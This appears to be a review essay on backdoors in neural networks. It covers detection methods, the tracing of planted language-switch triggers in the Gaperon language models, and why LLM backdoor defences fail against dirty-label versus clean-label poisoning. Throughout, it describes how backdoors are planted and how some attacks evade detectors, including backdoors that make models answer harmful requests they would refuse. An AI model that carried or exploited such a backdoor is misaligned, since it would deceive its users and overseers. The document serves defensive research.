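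### Clustering whole layers

Two older methods, both from 2018, look for poisoned training examples in the activations of a whole layer. They rely on the idea that a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" produces different activations from a real speed-limit sign. Activation clustering takes all examples with the same label, compresses their activations into a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. It treats the smaller group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, then gives example i the score

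s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)²

where a_i is its activations and ā is the average for its label. The examples with the highest scores are suspects.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on a small network trained on CIFAR10 with a BadNets-style patch. For spectral signatures, the table gives the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

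| Share of training set poisoned | Poisoned examples found by clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 54.5% |

Clustering probably failed because of its size limit. Tamang's version flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of the examples with that label. CIFAR10 has ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of the whole set means half of the target class is poisoned, which is above that limit.

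Tamang has no explanation for the spectral failure, but the same proportions may explain it. When there are equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the average lies halfway between the two groups. Squaring the distance from that average then gives both groups similar scores, even if they are perfectly separate. At 5% poisoning, a third of the target class is poisoned, so the poisoned group is still twice as far from the average as the clean group. Neither failure is evidence that the backdoor shares neurons with normal work.

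Settings also matter in models that process code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found better settings for spectral signatures than the usual ones in two-thirds of the attack scenarios they tested. In one scenario, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the usual defence, but only 4.3% with better settings. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, reports poor results for both methods, but that study used poisoning without a trigger, so its results are weak evidence about backdoors.

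Attackers can also train a network so that clean and triggered images produce similar activations across a whole layer, as Adap-Blend does. Cheng and colleagues found that the neurons most important to this attack still took much higher values on triggered images, so the similarity across the layer did not hide the trigger in individual neurons.

### Triggers that stay within the normal range

UNIT is less suited to the opposite case, where a trigger gives each neuron a value that is also common on clean pictures. Only the combination of values is unusual, so a ceiling on each neuron's value removes nothing.

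The earlier road-sign classifier that used its class scores instead of a reader unit comes close to this. Its octagon and triangle neurons each reach 1 on their own signs, and the sticker raises both by 1. On a stickered stop sign, a ceiling of 1 lowers the octagon neuron from 2 to 1 and leaves the triangle neuron at 1. "Stop" then scores 1 and "speed limit" scores 0.75 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, so the attack still works. Lowering both ceilings equally doesn't help because both scores shrink in proportion.

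Activation ceilings would work better against the version of the backdoor with a reader unit. The shared neurons could stay within their normal range, but the reader unit is almost always inactive on clean pictures, so UNIT could lower that unit's ceiling nearly to zero.

The two-population indices also weaken when the trigger causes only a small change. If the sticker raised the mean in the worked example by 1 instead of 6, the divergence would be about 0.006 instead of 0.38. A method that analyzes several neurons together could still detect the unusual combination of values.

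Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against an attacker who tries to make triggered activations resemble clean ones. They trained networks with a BadNets backdoor and added a penalty for differences between the two. The strongest penalty reduced the average squared difference from 0.111 to 0.0015, and the attack still worked on every triggered picture. UNIT then reduced the attack's success rate to 0.9%. Cheng and colleagues explain that triggered activations were still slightly too high, so UNIT could clip them. The small average difference doesn't show that every neuron stayed within its clean range, and they tried only one simple trigger.

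Some backdoors work only on inputs from one original class, so the network has to combine the trigger with normal features. UNIT reduced the success rate of these attacks from about 98% to at most 4.4%. Another published attack makes clean and triggered activations more alike, and BNA reduced its success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%.

UNIT was less successful against two recent clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these attacks change activations too subtly for UNIT to find good ceilings, but don't test this explanation. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes a backdoor spread across many neurons, which would be another demanding test.

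## Tracing a trigger planted during pretraining in the Gaperon language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, where a backdoor produces a single wrong label. In a language model, a trigger can switch on a complex behavior that the model also shows in normal use, such as writing in French. Researchers can find the parts of the model that handle ordinary French and check whether the trigger uses the same ones.

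The French research institute Inria planted harmless triggers in its Gaperon models, which makes this comparison possible. Three studies from 2026 traced these triggers through attention heads, layers and SAE features. The studies share authors with each other and with the team that built the models, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### Two harmless triggers

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Later papers call the smallest model "1B".

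Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. For each trigger, Godey and colleagues prepared 25,600 passages that begin in natural English and switch to the target language after the trigger. They scattered these passages through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. The model saw each passage once, and trigger tokens made up at most 0.00005% of the training data.

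They then added the triggers to 1,000 new English passages and counted how often each model switched language:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

As in the sign classifier, the trigger and ordinary French must share some computation at the output. The open question is how much earlier in the model this sharing begins.

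### Heads that carry both the trigger and ordinary language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching on the attention heads of all three models. To find the heads that carry the trigger, they built inputs from an English passage, a trigger and a French or German continuation. They also made ten fake triggers for each language, which were Latin sequences with the same number of tokens as the real one. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output from runs with the real trigger, and measured

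Δ = log p(first token of the continuation, with the head replaced) − log p(the same token, with nothing replaced)

A large Δ means that the head's output makes the model more likely to switch language.

They found the heads for ordinary language in a similar way, but without any trigger. They ran the model on an English passage and replaced one head's output with its average output on translated passages. They did this for French and German, and also for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models.

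Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten strongest heads on each list. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten have x heads in common, the index is

J = x / (20 − x)

An index of 0.33 therefore means that five of the ten heads are the same (5/15). The index between each trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, or from three to six shared heads. In the 8B model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German.

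The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, giving an index below 0.01. The chance that they would share five or more is less than one in a million.

This baseline is lenient because it treats every head as equally likely to make either list. Some heads may strongly affect the next word whatever the reason for the change, and would tend to appear on both lists. A comparison with the list of heads for an unrelated change in the output would have been a harder test.

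The Italian and Spanish results rule out another explanation, that planting the triggers created these heads. Both languages relied on many of the same heads as French and German, so the heads seem to handle output language in general.

A head on both lists could still write a different vector in each case, so Lasnier and colleagues took the strongest shared head in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero.

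So these heads tend to write something language-specific that the trigger and ordinary text partly share. The overlap can be modest, as with French in the 8B model, where the figure is 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

### What happened without the shared heads

Patching shows that a head's output can push the model towards French, but the model might switch to French just as well without that head. To test this, Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the actual continuation. They compared the result with removing the same number of random heads.

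Removing the shared heads for German raised perplexity in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, removing them had a noticeable effect only in the smallest model. It made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models, whether after the trigger or after ordinary French text.

The German heads, at least as a group, therefore contribute causally to both the trigger and the normal task. The French heads in the two larger models can contribute to both, but neither depends on them. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. This is plausible, but the ablations don't identify any.

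Neither result gives a defender a reliable way to remove only the backdoor. Removing the German heads would damage the model's ordinary German along with the trigger, and removing the French heads would leave the French trigger working in the larger models.

### The route of the French trigger

The shared heads also come late in the network. In the 8B model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the three clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. But when Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they found that information about the trigger collects much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model.

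Other models may also recognise triggers early. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, disabled parts of a different 32-layer model that had been given a backdoor through fine-tuning. No single block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced what happens in between. They studied only the French trigger in the 8B model, because the German one gave inconsistent results. As their measure, they took the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English words, which I'll call the French lead. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. They then copied one component's output from the first run into the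 second and calculated

recovery = (lead after copying − lead with noise) / (lead with trigger − lead with noise) × 100%

The median French lead was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of 6.4. A component with 62% recovery therefore raises the lead by about 4 points on its own.

They describe three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into a single signal at the trigger's last token.
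2. In the middle layers, the residual stream carries this signal forward at that position.
3. In layer 31, the last block of neurons turns the signal into high scores for French words.

The first stage doesn't depend on any one head, so removing a single head would do little to the backdoor. The strongest head had a recovery of about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

Kulumba and colleagues infer from shuffling experiments that these heads first assemble each of the trigger's three words from its tokens and then add the words together, in a way that depends little on their order. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, complete reversal, still worked 70% of the time. But when they shuffled the nine tokens across the words, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact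 trigger.

This resembles the earlier example of coding by combination, except that each neuron there also had a normal feature. When the tokens were shuffled, none of the heads in these early layers had a noticeable effect, which shows that their contribution depends on the trigger's words being intact. The same heads might assemble other unusual words in the same way, but Kulumba and colleagues did not test whether they have other functions.

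*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) provides some evidence for this from a much smaller model, a toy with 338,000 parameters in which certain word combinations triggered negative output. The backdoor needed attention heads, but heads taken unchanged from a clean model worked. The important changes were in the blocks of neurons and in the numbers that represent the trigger words at the input. Attention heads can therefore pass a trigger along without being trained to do so.

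### A signal that language probes miss

The second stage is the most surprising. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. With the trigger, however, they mostly classified the model's state as English in the middle and later layers, especially from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French again only at the very end.

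When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations at the trigger's last token with those from a noise run, the French lead disappeared whichever layer they chose, which showed that the signal was still there. They conclude that it travels in a part of the residual stream at right angles to the direction for ordinary French, so a defence that looks for French-like activity would miss it.

To check the angle between the signal and the French direction, Kulumba and colleagues estimated the French direction from 30 sentence pairs, subtracting each English sentence's activations from those of its French translation. The 30 estimates agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes fail, they disagreed so much that their average has little meaning. The researchers write that there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and they rely on the patching experiments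 instead.

The probes' output may also have a simpler explanation. Kulumba and colleagues trained them on French and English sentences, so the probes may have learned to detect the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label until the model selects its next word. A fairer comparison would use English prompts that ask for a French translation, where the text so far is English but the next word should be French. If the probes classified those prompts as French and triggered prompts as English, the case for a separate route would be much stronger.

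The probe results show that a detector for French doesn't work as a detector for this trigger, but a detector trained on the trigger itself might still find it easily in the middle layers.

Patching at the last token is also weaker evidence about removing the backdoor than it might seem. A language model computes its next word from the activations at the last position, so replacing them disrupts everything else the model was doing there. In 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues read, random noise led to degenerate text such as repeated characters or fragments of code. When they repeated their main measurements with common English words instead of noise, the results for the later layers barely changed. However, the estimate for layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so the exact layer where the signal forms is uncertain.

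### How a separate route can end in shared parts

Lasnier and colleagues emphasise that the trigger takes over existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a separate pathway. Both can be right, partly because they mostly describe different layers. The probes lose the signal from layer 17 to layer 26, and the clearest shared heads come after layer 26.

The other reason is that two signals can pass through the same component without sharing a direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary French text sets one direction in the residual stream, f, to 1, and the trigger sets another direction, t, to 1. A late component reads both and computes

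push towards French = f + t

A probe that reads only f outputs 0 for the trigger, and the language probes' outputs were close to 0. But the component responds equally to the trigger and to ordinary French, so removing it would stop both. A defender who could find t could instead erase t and leave French intact.

In the 8B model, the most important late component is the block of neurons in layer 31, with a recovery of about 62%. The attention heads of layer 17 came next at 22%, but their contribution varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the block in layer 31 treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, which fits the probes' return to "French" at the end. But the researchers used ordinary French only as a reference for the probes and directions, and did not patch the block on ordinary French text. The block contains thousands of neurons, so the trigger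 and ordinary French could use different ones.

The two studies also agree less well on the heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that clearly strengthened the signal, apart from the unstable contribution in layer 17. This suggests that the shared French heads contribute little, which agrees with the finding that the 8B model kept its French when they were removed. The evidence that the French trigger depends on shared parts is therefore stronger for the last block of neurons than for the heads.

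### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) asked roughly whether a defender could find something like t. They trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models and searched the dictionaries for features related to the triggers. They looked at activations from the residual stream, the output of the attention heads and the output of the neuron blocks.

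For each feature, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two kinds of ordinary text. One was a set of translation requests, so that a feature for "write French next" would not pass as a trigger detector. The other was a sample of the models' training data, with roughly 100 million tokens. They scored each feature with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which a feature fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. F1 is high only when both are high. One feature in layer 31 had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%, so its F1 was only 0.32.

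A feature with a high F1 detects the trigger but may have no effect on what the model writes, so Antoun and colleagues ran two more tests. In ablation, they set up to ten selected features to zero and measured how much less often the trigger switched the language. In steering, they added one feature's direction to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched languages.

The table shows the best results for the residual stream and the two other sites combined, in layer 15 of the 8B model with the paper's main type of SAE. About 0.02% of the examples in the SAEs' ordinary training data were triggered, compared with about 1% in the enriched data.

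| Trigger | SAE training data | Best F1 | Steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| French | Enriched | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| German | Enriched | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The second and third rows show the sharpest contrast. For French with enriched data, the researchers could detect the trigger, suppress it and imitate it. For German with ordinary data, they could detect it almost as well but could hardly control it. However, these rows differ in both language and training data. With enriched data, the researchers suppressed the German trigger even more completely than the French one and failed only at steering.

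The figures in a row can come from different SAEs because each is the best result from a search over settings. But one SAE did well on most of the tests. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999 for both triggers. Ablation with this SAE reduced switching from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German, and steering produced French on 89% of prompts.

The difference between detecting the trigger and controlling the language switch was clearest when Antoun and colleagues compared the three kinds of activations. With enriched data, all three had features that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.000, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control. Steering the features from the attention heads and neuron blocks produced French on at most 2% of prompts, and ablating them reduced switching by at most two percentage points.

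These features show that part of a network can respond almost perfectly to a trigger without affecting the result. The residual stream already contains the signal by layer 15, so a head or neuron block there can react to it and add output that later layers don't need. A defender who pruned the parts that responded most selectively to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor intact.

In layer 12 of the 1B model, by contrast, the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.246, but ablating the selected features reduced switching by 86 percentage points. Features that fire on a lot of ordinary text can evidently carry much of a trigger's effect.

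### Dedicated directions, with some reservations

A feature with an F1 of 1.000 almost never fired on about 100 million tokens of ordinary text, so it is dedicated to the trigger in the sense used for neurons. Removing features like this from the residual stream suppressed the backdoor, which suggests that the model carries the trigger in the middle layers along a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. This is better evidence for a separate pathway than the language probes provide, because the comparison included translation requests.

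It also shows that someone who has the trigger can easily find the signal. Layer 15 comes just before the layers where the language probes fail, and ablation stayed effective across much of the early and middle residual stream in a separate search through the layers.

The SAE may exaggerate how separate the direction is. When 1% of the SAE's training data contains triggers, training strongly favors giving the trigger its own dictionary entry. Antoun and colleagues also trained a second type of SAE on the same enriched data. Its French detectors in layer 15 reached an F1 of 1.000, but its features gave almost no control over French. Steering succeeded 2% of the time, and ablation caused a drop of six percentage points. When SAE features fail to control a backdoor, the cause may therefore be the SAE rather than the model.

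The separation had disappeared by the last layer. The best French feature there mostly promoted common French words such as articles and prepositions. Steering with the selected features produced French on at most 3% of prompts. The trigger still worked after these features were ablated, with a switching rate of 77% compared with 71% before. Antoun and colleagues interpret the features as traces of a language selection that has already happened. This is consistent with the third stage of the French route, in which the trigger's signal becomes ordinary French output.

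### SAEs that had never seen a trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add triggered passages to the SAE's training data. To approximate this situation, Antoun and colleagues removed every triggered passage from the data before training SAEs on it.

In layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still contained features that responded to the triggers. The best F1 was 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with one feature made the model write French on 91% of prompts, and steering with another made it write German on 93%.

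A single direction was enough to produce German here, so the earlier attempt to steer towards German probably failed because the features that detected the German trigger were the wrong direction. Antoun and colleagues instead attribute that failure to the small amount of German in the training data, which was less than 1%. If the direction was the problem, "the German trigger is present" and "write German" are separate features in layer 15, and the later layers connect them.

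The researchers couldn't run a proper ablation test with the SAEs that steered well. Ablation requires replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and this alone cut switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. The drop could be further evidence that the trigger's signal isn't made of ordinary features, since these SAEs were trained only on ordinary text and couldn't reproduce it. Poor reconstruction is an equally good explanation, because replacing activations with the reconstructions of some SAEs trained on enriched data also erased the backdoor.

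The result was different at layer 26, where detection was poor, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French. Ablation there reduced switching from 75% to 39% for the French trigger and from 92% to 39% for the German one. This is some of the best evidence for shared directions in the three studies, because both triggers partly depended on features that the SAEs had learned entirely from text without triggers. The French features also fired on much more ordinary text than triggered text. Finding out how many of a backdoor's features are mixed in this way would require a count across many features.

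These results are less encouraging for a defender than they look, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to decide which features to test, even though the SAEs were trained on text without triggers. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have the same tens of thousands of features but no such way to choose among them. They might find a feature that makes the model write French, but every bilingual model should have one. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from a trigger to its effect still requires examples of the trigger.

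### What the two triggers share with each other

The two backdoors in these models also share components with each other, and the overlap is greater in the larger models. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers, with an F1 of at least 0.8 for each, in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible. In the 1B model, they found no such features in 10 layers. Lasnier and colleagues found the same trend in attention heads. The Jaccard index between the top heads for the French and German triggers rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the largest.

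A feature that activates on two triggers but not on ordinary text is still dedicated to backdoors. It might represent something like "an odd Latin phrase that signals a change of language". Removing it could disable both backdoors without harming the model's normal work.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, taught Gaperon-8B to ignore one of its language triggers by training it on text in which the trigger appeared but the English continued. This took only 20 training steps and also disabled the other language trigger. It weakened a backdoor that the researchers had added later, which made the model write in lower case. In a Llama model with similar backdoors, the same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

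Bouger and colleagues point out that all their triggers had the same form, a sequence of three uncommon words. The model may have learned to ignore any sequence like that. If so, the result would be weak evidence about other kinds of triggers. The method also did not always generalize from one backdoor to another. Two backdoors that made the Llama model output a fixed sentence mostly still worked after the others were removed.

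### From heads and features to neurons

None of these experiments tests whether a single neuron serves both the trigger and normal text. An attention head isn't a neuron, and patching layer 31 replaced a whole block's output at once. An SAE feature is a direction that can involve many neurons, so it could be dedicated to the trigger even if every one of those neurons also does normal work, as in the earlier rotated code.

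*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It studies other language models, mainly five with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoors came from fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights, and they made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The defense first searches for word fragments that have the same effect as the trigger. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing these fragments with its average on normal prompts, which here include harmful requests without a trigger.

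The method flags a neuron in either of two cases:

- The neuron is already active on normal prompts, and the trigger raises its activation by more than a fixed amount and by more than a fixed proportion, either 25% or 50% depending on the model.
- The trigger changes the sign of its activation by more than a fixed amount.

A neuron that averages 4 on normal prompts and 7 with the trigger would qualify under the first rule. Such neurons by definition respond to both normal inputs and the trigger, so they meet the weaker standard for a shared neuron.

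Li and colleagues then scaled down the weights of the flagged neurons, which made up about 0.1% of the total. The average attack success rate with the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on normal tasks. But when they scaled the weights down almost to zero, performance on coding and conversation collapsed. The models apparently needed these neurons for normal work too. Similarly, in the image classifiers, limiting a neuron's range did less harm than setting it to zero.

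The experiment still doesn't show that individual neurons do both jobs. Some of the flagged neurons could serve the backdoor and others normal tasks, and removing them all would affect both. Li and colleagues didn't measure how far the two groups overlap. Also, some of what they call neurons are outputs of the last step in a block, which are coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons in the sense used here.

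The comparison is also ambiguous because it can flag a neuron that only tracks whether the model agrees to help. Suppose a neuron averages 4 when the model agrees and 0 when it refuses. Its average over harmless and harmful prompts is 2, and the trigger raises it to 4, so the method flags it. This neuron is involved in the backdoor only because the model has agreed to help, much as a neuron for French words would be active after the French trigger. It would count as shared, but it would not have gained an extra branch for the trigger.

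Gaperon would suit a stricter test because researchers know its triggers and can measure ordinary French separately. They could patch the neurons in layer 31 one at a time, first with activations from triggered prompts and then with those from ordinary French text, to check whether the same neurons raise the scores of French words in both cases.

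## How many of a backdoor's features also serve normal inputs

The researchers who traced the Gaperon triggers found some SAE features that served both a trigger and ordinary text, but they didn't measure how common such features are. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* reports a count for 54 backdoored language models, one for each combination of three base models (7 to 9 billion parameters), three datasets, three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a phrase and a style of writing) and two poisoning methods. The methods are dirty-label poisoning, which changes the labels of triggered examples, and clean-label poisoning, which doesn't.

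Their most detailed results are for Gemma-2-9B-IT, trained to sort AG News articles by topic. An attacker might want such a model to classify articles about world affairs (the source class) as "sports" (the target class) when they contain the trigger.

### Two models and two inputs

The researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned one, each on clean and triggered inputs. For each of the four combinations, they measured the margin g, which is the model's score for the target label minus its score for the source label. The interaction effect is

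I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

where the first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered). I is the part of the shift that appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger.

With the dirty-label style trigger, the margin rose by 15.4 in total. The trigger alone raised it by 0.3 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights alone raised it by 1.4 on clean inputs. The remaining 13.7, or 89% of the total, came from the interaction between the trigger and the poisoned weights. For the other two dirty-label triggers, the interaction accounted for 87% and 97% of the total.

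Any good backdoor should produce a large interaction effect, because the attacker wants the poisoned weights to do nothing without the trigger. The effect confirms that the attack works but doesn't show which features it uses. To find them, the researchers multiplied each SAE feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the target label over the source label. They then selected the 60 features for which this product changed most between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered inputs.

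They sorted these features into four types. The table gives an example of each, with its average activation in the four conditions.

| Type | Feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | f117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | f22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | f70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
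| Weight-modified | f837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The mixed feature is the most obvious candidate for sharing, since it is active on clean articles and the trigger raises it further. Such features were much more common in clean-label backdoors. These are the counts for Gemma on AG News:

| Backdoor | Interaction | Mixed | Suppressed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, rare word | 35 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
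| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, style | 29 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Clean-label, rare word | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Clean-label, style | 16 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings. Overall, mixed features made up 19% of the top features in dirty-label backdoors and 46% in clean-label ones.

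Like mixed features, suppressed and weight-modified features are active on normal inputs. The trigger works partly by switching suppressed features off, as it does with the third neuron in the small watermarked network described earlier. Together, these three types make up 53% of the top features in dirty-label backdoors and 79% in clean-label ones.

### What counts as mixed

A feature is classed as "mixed" if it fits no other rule, so the number of mixed features depends on the other rules' cutoffs. Each rule uses a threshold, normally 2, and a margin of either a tenth of the feature's average activation over the four conditions or 0.5, whichever is larger.

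For f70759, the average is 33.8 and the margin is 3.4. The rules then work as follows:

1. To be an interaction feature, its activation in the poisoned model with the trigger would have to exceed 2 × (28.7 + 3.4), or about 64. It is only 52.9.
2. To be weight-modified, its average in the poisoned model, 40.8, would have to exceed twice its average in the clean model plus the margin, or about 60.
3. To be suppressed, it would have to fall below 3.4 when the poisoned model meets the trigger, but it rises.

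So the feature is mixed. With a threshold of 1.5 instead of 2, the first cutoff would be about 48, and the paper's example of a mixed feature would be classified as an interaction feature.

The leftover class can also contain features that do no normal work. Suppose a feature detects the trigger phrase in both models, with an activation of 20 when the phrase is present and 0 when it isn't. It isn't an interaction feature, because it responds to the phrase just as strongly in the clean model, and it also fails the other two tests. Under the rule, it would count as mixed even though it responds only to the trigger.

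A more serious problem is that some interaction features may be ordinary features for the target label. The researchers appear to average activations only over source-class inputs, such as articles about world affairs. An ordinary "sports" feature would barely activate on those articles until the backdoor made the model answer "sports". It would then count as an interaction feature, even though it also activates on normal sports articles. The researchers' method of picking the top features makes this more likely, because it favours features that push the model towards the target label.

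They also used public SAEs that other groups had trained on unpoisoned models, so every feature in them was learned without the backdoor and presumably responds to something in ordinary text. An interaction feature that is inactive on the test's clean articles may therefore not be dedicated to the trigger. Testing the same features on target-class articles, or on a large sample of ordinary text as Antoun and colleagues did, would show how many are dedicated.

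### How far the numbers move

Clean-label backdoors had a larger share of mixed features in all three models, across all 16 combinations of four thresholds (from 1.5 to 3) and four minimum margins. But the size of the difference varied widely. On Gemma, it was 27 percentage points in the main setting and between 5 and 19 points in the other 15.

Changing the SAE made an even bigger difference. The table shows the share of top features classed as mixed, with the threshold kept at 2.

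| Model | SAE | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Main results | 15.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma | Four variants | 25.9–30.7% | 32.8–36.7% |
| Llama | Main results | 18.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama | Two variants | 4.4–5.9% | 87.8–91.5% |
| Qwen | Main results | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen | Two variants | 23.7–28.2% | 36.7–39.3% |

The gap between the two kinds of poisoning shrinks to 3–8 points with the Gemma variants and grows to more than 80 points with the Llama variants.

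Some of the threshold results also can't be right as described. Raising the threshold makes the test for interaction features stricter, so their share of a fixed set of features can only stay the same or fall. But on Llama, with the usual margin, they made up 76% of dirty-label features at a threshold of 1.5, 49% at 2, 92% at 2.5 and 95% at 3. Perhaps the set of features changed between runs, or the code differed from the printed rule. The direction of the contrast is therefore more believable than any particular percentage.

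### Shared neurons or a poor dictionary

Even a reliable count of mixed features wouldn't be a count of shared neurons, partly because a dictionary entry may poorly match the directions the model uses.

This is a particular risk when the SAE was trained without examples of the backdoor. Suppose the SAE has an entry for a normal feature, with an activation of 28 on clean articles. Poisoning adds a new trigger direction at 53 degrees to that entry (cosine 0.6), and no entry in the dictionary matches it. If the trigger moves the model's activations by 40 along its own direction, the old entry's activation rises by 0.6 × 40 = 24, to 52. These invented numbers are almost the same as those for f70759, but the trigger and the normal feature have clearly different directions, so a defender with a better dictionary could separate them.

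Counting mixed features can also miss shared neurons, because features with separate entries can still depend on the same neurons. So the number of shared neurons can be higher or lower than the number of mixed features.

### Defences that fail on opposite attacks

The difference between the two kinds of poisoning would matter to defenders if it explained why their methods fail. The researchers tested four existing defences, each based on a different assumption about what a backdoor looks like inside a model.

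Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Their method searches for a single vector δ that has a similar effect when added to the activations in one layer. It minimises the average over many harmful requests of

loss(unwanted answer, with δ) − loss(safe answer, with δ)

where a low loss means that the model is likely to give that answer. The method then fine-tunes the model to answer safely even with δ added, and repeats both steps. This resembles the vector that Iwahana and colleagues used for image classifiers. The defender doesn't need the trigger but does need examples of wanted and unwanted answers. In the original tests, BEEAR reduced the success of backdoors planted through human feedback from over 95% to under 1%.

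In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs but more abruptly when a trigger is present. They measure this change with the average of 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}), where h_l is the activation vector after layer l. Their method disturbs clean inputs to increase this average, then fine-tunes the model to keep it low. It needs only 100 clean examples and under four minutes on one processor. In one test, it reduced attack success from 65% to 0.5%.

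*RepGuard* learns masks intended to separate suspicious shortcut features from those the task needs. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training loss has no upper limit, so examples whose labels contradict the model's prediction can have a very strong effect on the weights. Their deceptive cross-entropy loss (DeCE) limits that effect, but the defender must control training to use it.

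The table gives the average attack success rate on Llama after each defence.

| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* attributes this pattern to the types of features each backdoor uses. According to the paper, BEEAR and CROW work on dirty-label backdoors because those depend on isolated interaction features, but fail on clean-label backdoors, whose features also serve normal inputs. RepGuard and DeCE, it says, are better suited to these shared features.

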